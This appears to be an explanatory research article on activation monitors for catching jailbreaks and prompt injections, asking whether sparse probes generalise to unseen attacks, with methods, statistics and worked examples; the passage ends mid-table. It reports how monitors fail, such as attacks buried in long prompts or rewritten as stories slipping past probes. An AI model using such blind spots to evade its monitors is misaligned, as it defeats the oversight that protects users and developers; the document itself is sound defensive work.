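# Do activation monitors that read fewer internal values generalise better to unseen attacks?

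## What an activation monitor reads, and what makes it sparse

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads some of a large language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, and flags inputs or outputs that look like misuse. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the monitor adds little computation. Developers train monitors on attacks they have already collected, mixed with harmless text. People will try other attacks once a monitor is deployed, so one that recognises only the attacks in its training data is of limited use.

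A monitor can read thousands of activations or only a handful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind began a 2025 project roughly expecting that monitors that read fewer activations would work better on new attacks. Such monitors might have fewer chances to learn shortcuts, or spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not in new data. For example, if most of the harmless training examples are emails and none of the attacks are, a classifier can do very well on that data by recognising email formatting. Whether having fewer inputs helps depends a good deal on what "fewer inputs" means, and researchers use the word "sparse" for several different arrangements.

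The attacks are mainly jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get around a model's safety training, for instance by wrapping a forbidden request in a role-play. A prompt injection hijacks the model's instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the hostile instruction in an email, document or tool output that the model processes while working for someone else. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), which tests attack detectors on 18 datasets, also includes undisguised harmful requests and attempts to extract hidden system instructions.

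### Where the activations come from

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. At any depth, the result is the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, and the model computes one for every token at every layer.

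A layer has two parts, attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head reads the residual streams of the current and earlier tokens, weights them, and adds a mixture to the current token's stream, so the vector at the last token of a prompt can carry information about the whole prompt. The MLP works on one token at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as computing n = g(x·W_in) and adding n·W_out to the stream, where x is the residual vector, W_in and W_out are learned matrices, and g is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. The entries of n are the neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates.

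A monitor could read any of these, but it usually reads the residual stream at one layer. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to spot conversations where a model's answer could have serious consequences. The classifiers read layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers.

### The linear probe and its many tokens

The simplest monitor is a linear probe. It computes

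score = w·h + b

where h is the activation vector, w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and w·h means w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … over all the coordinates. Training picks w and b so that harmful examples score high and harmless ones low. The monitor raises a flag when the score exceeds a threshold, which the developer sets. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score measures how far the activation vector extends along it.

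A 500-token prompt produces 500 vectors at each layer, so the developer has to choose how to reduce them to one score. Last-token reading uses only the final vector. Mean pooling averages the token scores, which for a linear probe gives the same result as scoring the average vector. Maximum pooling has two versions, which can give different scores. One keeps the highest score that any token reaches. The other, described in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), takes the maximum of each coordinate separately and scores the resulting vector, which may not correspond to any token. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token.

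Which method works best seems to depend on where in the text the evidence is. McKenzie and colleagues found that reading only the last token consistently did poorly, while learned or averaged pooling did best, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. But averaging can fail badly on long prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts and tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks buried in very long prompts full of source code. The mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of these requests, because a few suspicious tokens barely change an average over so many. A linear probe that took the maximum of a moving average missed under 2%, but it flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the mean-pooled probe.

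A probe also has to suit the way its scores are pooled across tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token and scored them by the maximum over all tokens, and detection got worse in all six cases. The experiment didn't fit any directions on all the tokens, so this result is about a mismatch between fitting and scoring. We can therefore learn little from comparing a sparse probe with a dense one if the two pool their tokens differently.

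### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few items from a long learned list. Its encoder computes

z = σ(Wh + b)

where W has one row for each learned feature, b is now a vector with one constant per feature, and σ is a function that sets most of the results to zero, for example by keeping only the K largest. A decoder then multiplies each surviving entry of z by a direction that belongs to that feature and adds these up, which gives an approximation of h. Each entry of z is a latent.

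An SAE has far more latents than h has coordinates. Fomin used an SAE with 131,072 latents for Llama-3.1-8B. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used one of about the same width for Gemma-2-9B. On average, 114 of its latents were active at a token, fewer than one in a thousand. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept a person would recognise, but Smith and colleagues note that the latents active on an arbitrary sentence do not match crisp explanations all that well.

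### Four things that go by the name "sparse"

A dense probe may put weight on every activation at the place it reads, while a k-sparse probe gives zero weight to all but k of its inputs. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) applied k-sparse probes to MLP neurons, so when k is small, the probe reads only a few of the model's own activations. With k = 1, the classifier is a single neuron and a cut-off.

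A k-sparse probe on SAE latents uses only a small number of them. Kantamneni and colleagues kept 16 or 128 out of many thousands. But each latent is a weighted sum over every coordinate of h, followed by a cut-off, so even a probe on one latent depends on the entire activation vector. The restriction limits which directions the monitor can use, and the SAE learned those directions without seeing any labels.

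A monitor can also be sparse in where it reads, taking values from only a few layers, attention heads or tokens but putting dense weights on all of them. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes an earlier method of this sort, inference-time intervention, which fits one probe per attention head and selects the K heads whose probes are most accurate. In this sense, nearly every "dense" probe is already sparse. For example, a probe that reads the last token at one layer uses almost none of the values the model computed.

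Fomin trained a probe on all the SAE latents at once with an L2 penalty, which adds a term proportional to the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. This makes weights small without making them zero. The probe's inputs are sparse because most latents are zero on any given prompt, but its weights are not sparse, so a latent that fires only on the formatting of one dataset can still have a nonzero weight. People sometimes group such results with those from "sparse probes", but they are little evidence about whether reading *fewer* features helps.

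### The same direction can be sparse or dense

Sparsity also depends on the coordinates one uses to write the activations down. Take a toy model with two activations, h₁ and h₂, and suppose that harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in the sum of the two. A good linear probe is

score = 0.71·h₁ + 0.71·h₂

with weight on both coordinates (0.71 is 1/√2, which makes the weight vector one unit long). Now describe the same activations with axes turned by 45 degrees, so that u₁ = 0.71·(h₁ + h₂) and u₂ = 0.71·(h₂ − h₁). The same probe becomes score = u₁, with weights 1 and 0. The model has not changed and neither has any score, yet a dense probe has turned into a 1-sparse one.

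Forcing a probe to be sparse in the wrong coordinates can make its score depend on things unrelated to harm. The activation vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same sum, so the good probe gives both a score of 2.8. A probe that may read only h₁ gives them 3 and 1, because h₁ contains a share of u₂, which has nothing to do with harm. The L2 penalty on the good probe is 1 in either set of coordinates. The L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and drives many of them to exactly zero, is 1.41 in the original coordinates and 1 in the turned ones. Training with an L1 penalty therefore favours directions that happen to lie along the axes.

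It therefore matters whether a real model's axes mean anything, and for the residual stream there is no strong reason to think they do. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) estimates that if the coordinates are arbitrary, each is expected to hold about 1/√d of a feature's magnitude, where d is the number of coordinates. That is under 3% for the model studied, which has 1,280 coordinates. In the same experiments, however, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values, which the researchers tentatively attribute to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the weights in training. These extreme values do not show that any coordinate tracks a concept like harmful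 intent.

The function g acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change what the model computes. Ferrando and colleagues argue that this makes individual neurons more likely to mean something by themselves. Still, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons in early layers that respond to unrelated phrases, a sign of superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons. In middle layers they found neurons that look dedicated to one property of the context, such as the text being Python code. An SAE is an attempt to learn coordinates in which concepts are sparse, for activations that have no helpful axes of their own.

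### How hard is the test?

"Generalises to unseen attacks" can describe tests of very different difficulty. The easiest is an in-distribution test, which holds back a random sample of all the examples. The test examples are new, but they come from the same sources as the training data, so a monitor can still use any shortcut it learned from those sources.

A harder test leaves one type of attack, such as a family of jailbreaks, out of the training data. The test is then out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning its data differ in origin from the training data, but perhaps only partly, because the other prompts may still come from the same collections. Fomin makes this complaint about TaskTracker, an earlier activation-based detector.

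Leaving out whole datasets makes the test harder still. Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) trains on all the datasets but one, tests on the missing one, and repeats this for each. Six of the datasets Fomin used contain only attacks and five only harmless text, so a classifier can label their examples correctly just by recognising the source. An ordinary dense probe's AUROC, a measure of ranking where 1.0 is perfect, fell from 0.996 under random splits to 0.912 under LODO.

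The hardest attacker to defend against is one who adapts, trying prompts until one gets past the particular defence. No fixed dataset can reproduce this. Fomin reports that Nasr and colleagues (2025) got past twelve recent defences with adaptive attacks. Kramár and colleagues partly approximate such an attacker with a test set in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites each attack as a story. Their selected probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used published jailbreaks absent from its training data, and 42% of the rewritten attacks. Gemini rewrote each attack only once, without feedback from the monitor, because a more elaborate version with several rounds did not do significantly better.

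This order is a rule of thumb. In the same study, the mean-pooled linear probe missed 70% of the published jailbreaks and 48% of the stories, and it missed an even larger share of inputs that were merely long and not designed to evade it.

### AUROC and the false alarms it hides

AUROC, often shortened to AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC needs no threshold, so researchers like to use it to compare probes whose scores are on different scales.

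A monitor in use needs a threshold, and a high AUROC can hide poor detection at that threshold. A monitor that scores every attack above 98% of harmless prompts but below the other 2% has an AUROC of 0.98. If the developer can tolerate flagging only 1% of harmless prompts (a 1% false-positive rate), the threshold has to be higher than every attack's score, and the monitor catches none of them. Real cases show the same problem in a milder form. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but on the test data it caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. The best language model they tried as a monitor caught 55%.

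Even a 1% false-positive rate is high when attacks are rare. If 100 prompts in a million are attacks, a monitor that catches 43% of them at that rate raises 43 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. That may be acceptable if a flag sends the prompt to a slower and better classifier, but not if it blocks the user. McKenzie and colleagues recommend probes as a first filter of the former kind. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for Gemini, they gave errors on ordinary harmless traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless questions about security a weight of 2.

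The threshold also causes problems with new attacks, because the developer has to set it in advance. Bajwa and Poesio observe that the same threshold is not comparable between in-distribution and OOD data. On a new dataset, a monitor's scores may all fall below the threshold while attacks still score higher than harmless prompts. Its AUROC then stays high even though it flags nothing.

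## Choosing a few activations and fitting the monitor

To build a k-sparse monitor, a developer collects labelled prompts, runs them through the model, picks k of the resulting activations and fits a small classifier to them. The developer also has to choose k and the threshold. Picking the activations is the hard part. One MLP layer of the open model Pythia-6.9B has 16,384 neurons, and there are about 3 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose four of them. That is too many to try, so developers use approximate methods.

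Gurnee and colleagues proposed k-sparse probes to study how models represent information, not to catch attacks. Earlier researchers had ranked single neurons by importance. Gurnee and colleagues instead limited the classifier itself to k neurons and measured how its accuracy changed with k. They tested over 100 properties of text, such as its language, a word's part of speech or the occupation of a person it mentions, in seven Pythia models of different sizes.

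### Collecting prompts and activations

The harmless prompts matter as much as the attacks, because they determine which shortcuts the monitor can use. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a search for neurons that respond to politicians. A probe can't distinguish "politician" from "anything political" if the dataset contains only people's names, or from "person" if the other examples are random words. By the same reasoning, the harmless data for an attack monitor should include role-play, questions about security, and documents that happen to contain instructions.

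A good test score can hide this problem. One neuron in the study detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of positives caught, and 1.0 is perfect.) But paper titles made up less than half of everything the neuron responded to. The rest were section titles, which are so rare among random words that they barely affected the score. Harmless prompts that resemble attacks could be just as rare in a random sample of traffic and still cause most of the false alarms.

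In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how strongly concepts must be correlated before probes get worse at identifying them. They generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and topic, then repeated some of them so that certain concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, tended to occur together. Linear probes identified each concept about equally well until the correlation reached 0.5, and got worse after that. The sentences came from a simple artificial grammar, so the threshold may differ for real prompts.

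The result suggests that a developer doesn't need to remove a shortcut completely. If most of the harmless examples are emails, putting some attacks in emails too should help.

The developer then chooses a layer and a way of pooling activations across tokens, and records one row of numbers for each prompt. For properties of a whole text, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens. Developers also often rescale each activation to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training data, since several selection methods are sensitive to scale.

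### Scoring activations one at a time

The simplest method scores activation j by the difference of class means:

s_j = |mean of x_j over attacks − mean of x_j over harmless prompts|

and keeps the k highest. It takes a fraction of a second, but it ignores how much an activation varies within each class. Suppose one activation averages 10 on attacks and 9 on harmless prompts, with a standard deviation of 5, and another averages 0.5 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first has the larger difference (1 against 0.4), but the second separates the classes far better (by 4 standard deviations against 0.2). Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, acknowledge this weakness in their own SAE probes. Dividing by the standard deviation fixes it. They kept the plain version because Kantamneni and colleagues had found that normalising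 helped only when k was below 32.

Scoring activations separately also ignores how they relate to each other, and rescaling doesn't fix this. Two neurons that carry almost the same information get almost the same score, so the top k may all carry nearly the same signal. The method also misses an activation that doesn't differ between classes itself but would cancel noise in another.

Mutual information measures how much an activation reduces uncertainty about the label y:

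I(x_j; y) = H(y) − H(y | x_j)

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and H(y | x_j) is the average uncertainty left afterwards. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, H(y) is 1 bit, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Unlike the difference of means, mutual information gives a high score to a neuron that is either very high or very low on attacks and middling on harmless prompts. A linear probe can't use this pattern because it has only one weight for that neuron. Mutual information is also harder to estimate from a limited sample, and it still scores each activation separately.

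A third ranking uses the size of what a neuron adds to the residual stream:

c_j = |a_j| · ‖v_j‖

where a_j is the neuron's activation and ‖v_j‖ is the length of the vector that it adds per unit of activation. Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, rank neurons this way before fitting an L1 probe. A neuron with large activations may have a tiny output vector and so hardly affect the model, and this score takes that into account. But a large effect on the model is not the same as a difference between attacks and harmless prompts. A neuron that writes strongly on every prompt ranks near the top and is useless for telling them apart, so the method needs a further step that uses the labels.

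### Selecting with a penalty

Logistic regression with an L1 penalty considers all the activations together. It finds the weights w and constant b that minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where yᵢ is +1 for an attack and −1 for a harmless prompt. The first sum is the cost of classification errors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero would reduce the first sum by more than λ per unit. Once one neuron has a weight, a near-copy of it can't reduce the errors much further, so the copy usually stays at zero.

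To reach a chosen k, the developer starts with λ so large that every weight is zero and lowers it until k weights are nonzero. Gurnee and colleagues also used a gradual version called adaptive thresholding, in which they fit a probe on many neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights, refit the probe on the rest, and repeated. Scale matters here too, because an activation with small values needs a large weight to have any effect, and the penalty grows with the size of the weight.

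The penalty's way of handling near-copies can be a drawback. Which of two similar neurons survives may depend on a few training examples, and the one that drops out might be the one that responds to next month's attack. Gurnee and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of sparse probing: a search for the sparsest classifier can miss important neurons that happen to be redundant in the dataset. An elastic net reduces the problem by mixing in an L2 penalty:

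λ [α Σⱼ |wⱼ| + ((1 − α)/2) Σⱼ wⱼ²]

For two identical neurons, the weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) give the same scores and the same L1 penalty. Splitting the weight lowers the sum of squares from 1 to ½, so the L2 part of the penalty favours splitting it. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses α = 0.9 to select attention heads, which keeps the penalty mostly L1.

The L1 penalty also makes the surviving weights too small. For example, if a single weight's best value under squared error is 2, minimising ½(w − 2)² + λ|w| with λ = 0.5 gives w = 2 − λ = 1.5. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) address the same shrinkage in a different setting, where they write activations as sparse combinations of learned directions. To correct it, they keep the selected directions and refit the coefficients without the penalty.

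The same remedy works for a probe. We use the penalty to choose the k activations, then fit a logistic regression on those k without it. If the k activations separate the training examples perfectly, however, the unpenalised weights grow without limit, because larger weights always reduce the loss. Perfect separation happens easily when there are few attacks to train on, and a weak L2 penalty keeps the weights finite when it does.

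### How much the method matters

Gurnee and colleagues compared these methods for k from 1 to 8, averaging over models and properties. They also tried optimal sparse probing, which can find a provably best subset, but they limited the search to 50 preselected neurons and one minute.

| Selection method | F1 at k = 1 | F1 at k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
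| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 logistic regression | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The L1 method was the worst of the four non-random methods at k = 1 and the best at k = 8, perhaps because redundancy matters only when choosing several neurons. Still, the differences are small. Even eight random neurons did fairly well, although they probably came from the 1,024 neurons per layer that had already passed a filter on the difference of means.

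These are in-distribution scores, and for each property they come from the layer that did best on the test data, so they are somewhat optimistic. A developer also can't use them to tell which method picks neurons that respond to new attacks, because two methods may do equally well on familiar text with different neurons.

Some properties took far more neurons to detect than others. For the phrase "social security", the researchers found three neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases, but whose sum separated it almost perfectly from the other word combinations they looked at. Probes for false statements did poorly with few neurons, and their accuracy kept improving until about k = 1,024, where it reached 90% in the best layer. The researchers suspect that even this probe was detecting something like how unexpected a statement's ending was, rather than whether the statement was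 false.

Larger models represented properties more sparsely on average, but not always. A large model may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting, where a small one has a single neuron for capital letters. SAE latents can split concepts in a similar way. Mueller and colleagues found that probes generally needed about 10 latents before their performance levelled off, even for concepts as simple as tense. It's not obvious which of these cases the concept "this prompt is an attack" most resembles.

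### An illustration with four neurons

The invented numbers below show how four neurons respond to two kinds of attack, A and B. Each entry is a neuron's mean activation on one kind of attack minus its mean on harmless prompts, in standard deviations.

| Neuron | Attack A | Attack B | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.50 | 0.0 |
| n2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.15 | 1.1 |
| n3 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.30 | 0.2 |
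| n4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.9 |

The two best neurons by average are n1 and n3, but each barely responds to one of the attacks. The two best by minimum are n2 and n4, which respond moderately to both.

Choosing by the average gives the better pair for catching A and B themselves. Adding n1 and n3 separates A from harmless prompts by 3.2 and B by 2.4, while adding n2 and n4 gives 2.1 for each. But n2 and n4 might do better on a third attack, because a neuron that responds to both A and B may be responding to something that attacks have in common, whereas n1 may only be responding to a quirk of A. We can't tell from the table whether n2 and n4 would catch a third attack better.

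The average also depends on the mix of attacks in the training data. If nine in ten training attacks are of type A, the pooled differences are 2.70, 1.19, 0.42 and 0.91, and the method picks n1 and n2. Attack B then moves the sum by only 1.1, all of it from n2. A developer can avoid this by computing the difference separately for each kind of attack and taking the minimum. This requires knowing each example's kind and having enough examples of each, because the minimum of several noisy estimates is itself very noisy.

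### Keeping test prompts out of the selection

Cross-validation holds out each part of the data in turn, as leave-one-dataset-out testing does, but its parts, or folds, are usually random samples of the examples. Selecting the activations once, on all the data, and cross-validating only the final fit can give a worthless monitor an excellent score.

Suppose there are 50 attacks, 50 harmless prompts and 10,000 activations that are pure noise. By chance, the means of the 16 activations that best separate the two classes will differ by about 0.7 standard deviations each. Adding these activations up, with signs flipped so that attacks score higher, gives an AUROC of about 0.97 on these 100 prompts, but the AUROC on new prompts would be 0.5. Holding some of the 100 prompts back only when fitting the weights does little to correct the inflated score, because those prompts already influenced which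 activations were chosen.

So the developer has to repeat the selection inside each fold, along with any other choice the labels influence, such as the layer, using only that fold's training data. When the test leaves out a whole kind of attack, the developer can't use any examples of that attack in the ranking. In the four-neuron illustration, ranking on A alone puts n1 and n2 first, but including B would bring in n3 before the monitor had been tested on that "unseen" attack.

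Each fold may select different activations. That's fine for measuring performance, because the folds test the whole procedure rather than one list of neurons. Comparing the selections is also useful, since an activation chosen in every fold is less likely to reflect a quirk of one source. Fomin's coefficient-retention score applies a related idea to whole datasets.

### Choosing k and the penalty

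In the comparison by Gurnee and colleagues, F1 rose with every added neuron for every method. A developer who chose k on familiar data would therefore keep adding neurons, even though some of the improvement might come from shortcuts. To find out whether a smaller k helps with new attacks, the developer has to choose k using attacks left out of training.

With four kinds of attack, A to D, a developer could set D aside and use the other three to choose k. For a range of values of k, they would select activations and fit the monitor on A and B, then test it on C, and do the same with B left out and then with A left out. After taking the k with the best average or the best worst case across the three tests, they would select and fit again on A, B and C together. They would then test once on D, which would no longer be an unseen attack if it had influenced the choice of k. Ideally, the harmless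 prompts in each test would also come from new sources.

A dense probe's L2 penalty should be tuned in the same way as k, because it also controls how closely the probe fits the training data. A comparison that tunes k on unseen attacks but leaves the L2 penalty at its default favours the sparse probe.

### Starting from a handful of attacks

Holding back examples leaves fewer for training, and a developer may have very few of a new attack. In a study first presented at a 2025 workshop, Tyagi and Heimersheim tested how well probes work when such examples are scarce. They trained probes to detect spam emails from Gemma-2-9B's activations and dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B's. They compared balanced training sets with sets that had the same few positive examples but many more negative ones (1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for honesty).

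With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the average gains were 0.000 on spam and 0.007 on honesty. These averages cover the five probes with the highest AUROC, so a developer who had to pick a probe in advance might do worse. The researchers held back no positives for tuning and fixed the settings beforehand.

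The benefit of extra negatives did not reliably extend to new data. On spam text messages, which were absent from training, they lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-positive rate by 0.031 with 1 to 10 positives and by 0.059 with 50 to 150. Doubling the positives with variations written by GPT-4o-mini helped about as much as doubling them with real examples, but using such variations to multiply the positives by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to fit the style of the generated text.

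The study therefore doesn't establish a minimum number of positive examples. A few can be enough for a useful probe on an easy task, and Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that spam detection is easy for current models. The study also doesn't show that a few positive examples are enough to choose a few activations, because its SAE probes started from 1,024 latents.

There is a statistical reason to expect choosing to be harder. If an activation has a standard deviation of 1, the error in its estimated class difference is about √(1/n₊ + 1/n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With five of each, the error is 0.63. With five positives and 1,750 negatives it falls to 0.45, and adding more negatives would barely reduce it further. At that level of error, the largest apparent difference among 16,384 neurons that carry only noise would be around 1.8 standard deviations, which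 is more than the difference for either n2 or n4 in the four-neuron illustration.

### Setting the threshold

The last step is to choose the score above which the monitor flags a prompt. A logistic probe outputs a number between 0 and 1, and 0.5 is usually not the right cut-off. Developers often weight the training examples so that attacks and harmless prompts count equally, as Gurnee and colleagues did with their classes. If one in 10,000 prompts in real use is an attack, an output of 0.5 from a well-calibrated probe trained this way means a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack.

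It is better to set the threshold from the false-positive rate that the application can tolerate. The developer scores harmless prompts that were not used in selection or fitting, and sets the threshold so that the chosen share of them exceeds it. For a 1% rate and 1,000 prompts, ten should score above the threshold, which is so few that the true rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.7%. A 0.1% target would need 10,000 harmless prompts for the same relative precision. Harmless prompts, unlike new attacks, are usually easy to get, but they need to resemble the traffic that the monitor will see.

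## Theory: when reading fewer activations should and should not help

A probe can learn three kinds of pattern from its training data, which Smith and colleagues call noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is a coincidence in the particular training examples. For instance, a neuron might happen to be slightly more active on the 50 attacks in a training set, but not on new attacks from the same sources. A spurious correlation still holds on new examples from the same sources, but not on data from elsewhere. True signal holds on both.

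Reading fewer activations could help against noise, against shortcuts, or both, but the arguments for each are quite different. Theorems about noise favour sparse probes when few inputs matter. They give no guarantee about shortcuts, and in simple examples with shortcuts, sparse probes can do better or worse than probes that read more activations.

### Noise and the number of training examples

Ng (2004) proved the classic result in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*. Suppose a classifier has d inputs, but a small number s of them are enough to predict the label well. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty can then do nearly as well as the best classifier on those s inputs. The number of training examples this takes grows only with the logarithm of d, though it also depends on s, the size of the weights and how close to the best we want to get. Going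 from a thousand inputs to a million only doubles log d, so irrelevant inputs add little to the number of examples needed.

Rotationally invariant methods have no such guarantee. A method is rotationally invariant if rotating all the training and test inputs the same way leaves its predictions unchanged. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty is rotationally invariant, and so are support vector machines with the usual kernels and neural networks that start from symmetric random weights. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty isn't, because rotating the axes changes that penalty, as it did in the toy model with two activations.

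Ng showed that for every rotationally invariant method, there is a problem with d inputs where the label depends only on whether one input exceeds a cut-off, yet the method needs at least on the order of d/ε examples to get its error rate down to ε. The proof starts from the standard result that some linear classification problems with d inputs need that many examples whatever method one uses. Any of these problems can be rotated so that the direction separating the classes lies along the first axis. Only the first input then matters, and a method that searches for a few relevant inputs can find it from fewer examples. A rotationally invariant method makes the same predictions as it did before the rotation, so it still needs as many examples.

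The difference can be large in practice. Ng trained both kinds of logistic regression on 100 examples with one relevant input, and increased the total number of inputs to 1,000. The error stayed low with an L1 penalty but rapidly approached 50%, the rate expected from guessing, with an L2 penalty. The L1 penalty also gave clearly lower error with three relevant inputs, and when every input was relevant but each had half the weight of the one before.

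However, this lower bound is a worst case. Ng points out that support vector machines often work well with a huge number of inputs, despite being rotationally invariant, because their performance depends on how wide the gap between classes is relative to the spread of the data. If attacks and harmless prompts are far apart in a model's activations, a dense probe may need far fewer than d examples.

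More data also makes the problem less serious. In *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied logistic regression with more examples than inputs, where s of the d inputs determine the probability of each label. They measured how far a classifier's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible. With n examples, this excess is at least of order (d − 1)/n for any rotationally invariant method, and at most of order s·log(d)/n for a simple method that favours sparse weights. Both expressions shrink as n grows. With 4,000 inputs of which 10 matter, the numerators are 3,999 and about 83, but the bounds leave out constant factors, so we can't conclude that the dense probe is 48 times worse.

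This can happen even when nobody mislabels anything. A prompt that is harmful with probability 0.6 still gets labelled "attack" or "harmless", and that rounding is enough to make the classifier learn the wrong weights. Ghosh and colleagues showed that with probabilities as labels, a rotationally invariant method could recover the correct weights exactly if it had more examples than inputs.

*Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) includes a test on Fashion MNIST, a real dataset of small pictures of clothing. A rotationally invariant network and one biased towards sparse weights both reached 85% accuracy. Adding enough pixels of random noise to double the number of inputs affected the rotationally invariant network more.

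Ng's theorem is a decent reason to try a sparse probe if a developer has 50 attacks and thousands of activations, provided that a few of those activations carry most of the signal. It is a much weaker reason with thousands of attacks. Smith and colleagues say that noise is easy to ignore given enough data, and in their experiment both sparse and dense probes classified held-out prompts from the training sources almost perfectly. When both probes have learned to ignore noise, it can't explain much of a difference between them on new attacks.

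### Why the theorems don't cover shortcuts

All of these results assume that the test and training examples come from the same distribution. Under that assumption, a shortcut is a good input. If most of the harmless training examples are emails, an activation that tracks email formatting counts as one of the s relevant inputs, and an L1 penalty will tend to keep it. The theorem is about how many training examples it takes to learn to ignore inputs that are unrelated to the label in training, which doesn't include shortcuts.

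*Adversarial LassoNet* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that train a neural network while selecting a small set of inputs. One selected inputs by ordinary training loss, and the other added the loss on copies of the examples perturbed slightly in the direction that increased the loss most. Both were tested on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours predict the label in training but not in testing. The two methods selected nearly the same number of inputs, but the second was 4.4% more robust on the shifted test data, and its selections were 6.3% more reproducible.

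So sparsity alone doesn't determine how well a classifier generalises. But I'd hesitate to apply the method to attack monitors, because it relies on shortcuts being more sensitive to small perturbations than the signal is. There is no obvious reason why an activation that tracks email formatting should be more sensitive.

### Two worked cases

We can study shortcuts using invented data, where we know which inputs are shortcuts. Let y be +1 for an attack and −1 for a harmless prompt, with equal numbers of each. Each input is a multiple of y plus independent normal noise with variance 1, so an input with "mean 0.3y" averages 0.3 on attacks and −0.3 on harmless prompts.

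The dense probe weights each input by its mean on training attacks and flags a prompt if the weighted sum is above zero. No other classifier does better on these training sources. The sparse probe uses the same weights but reads only the inputs with the largest means.

Let A be the sum of the squared means over the signal inputs that a probe reads, and B the same sum over the shortcut inputs. On an attack from the training sources, the probe's score has a mean of A + B and a standard deviation of √(A + B). Writing Φ(z) for the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z, the accuracy is

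- Φ(√(A + B)) on the training sources,
- Φ(A/√(A + B)) if the shortcuts stop predicting the label,
- Φ((A − B)/√(A + B)) if the shortcuts reverse.

An attacker causes a reversal by putting an injection in an email when most of the harmless training examples were emails. Every activation that tracks email formatting then wrongly indicates that the attack is harmless.

In the *compact shortcut* case, 100 inputs each carry a little of the signal, with mean 0.3y, and one shortcut has mean 1.0y. The shortcut is the best single input. For the dense probe, A is 100 × 0.09 = 9 and B is 1.

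In the *compact signal* case, the signal is a single input with mean 1.5y, and the 100 shortcuts each have mean 0.3y. The best single input is now the signal. For the dense probe, A is 2.25 and B is 9.

| Case | Inputs read | Training sources | Shortcuts stop predicting | Shortcuts reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact shortcut | 1 | 84% | 50% | 16% |
| Compact shortcut | 16 | 94% | 81% | 59% |
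| Compact shortcut | 101 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Compact signal | 1 | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Compact signal | 16 | 97% | 88% | 68% |
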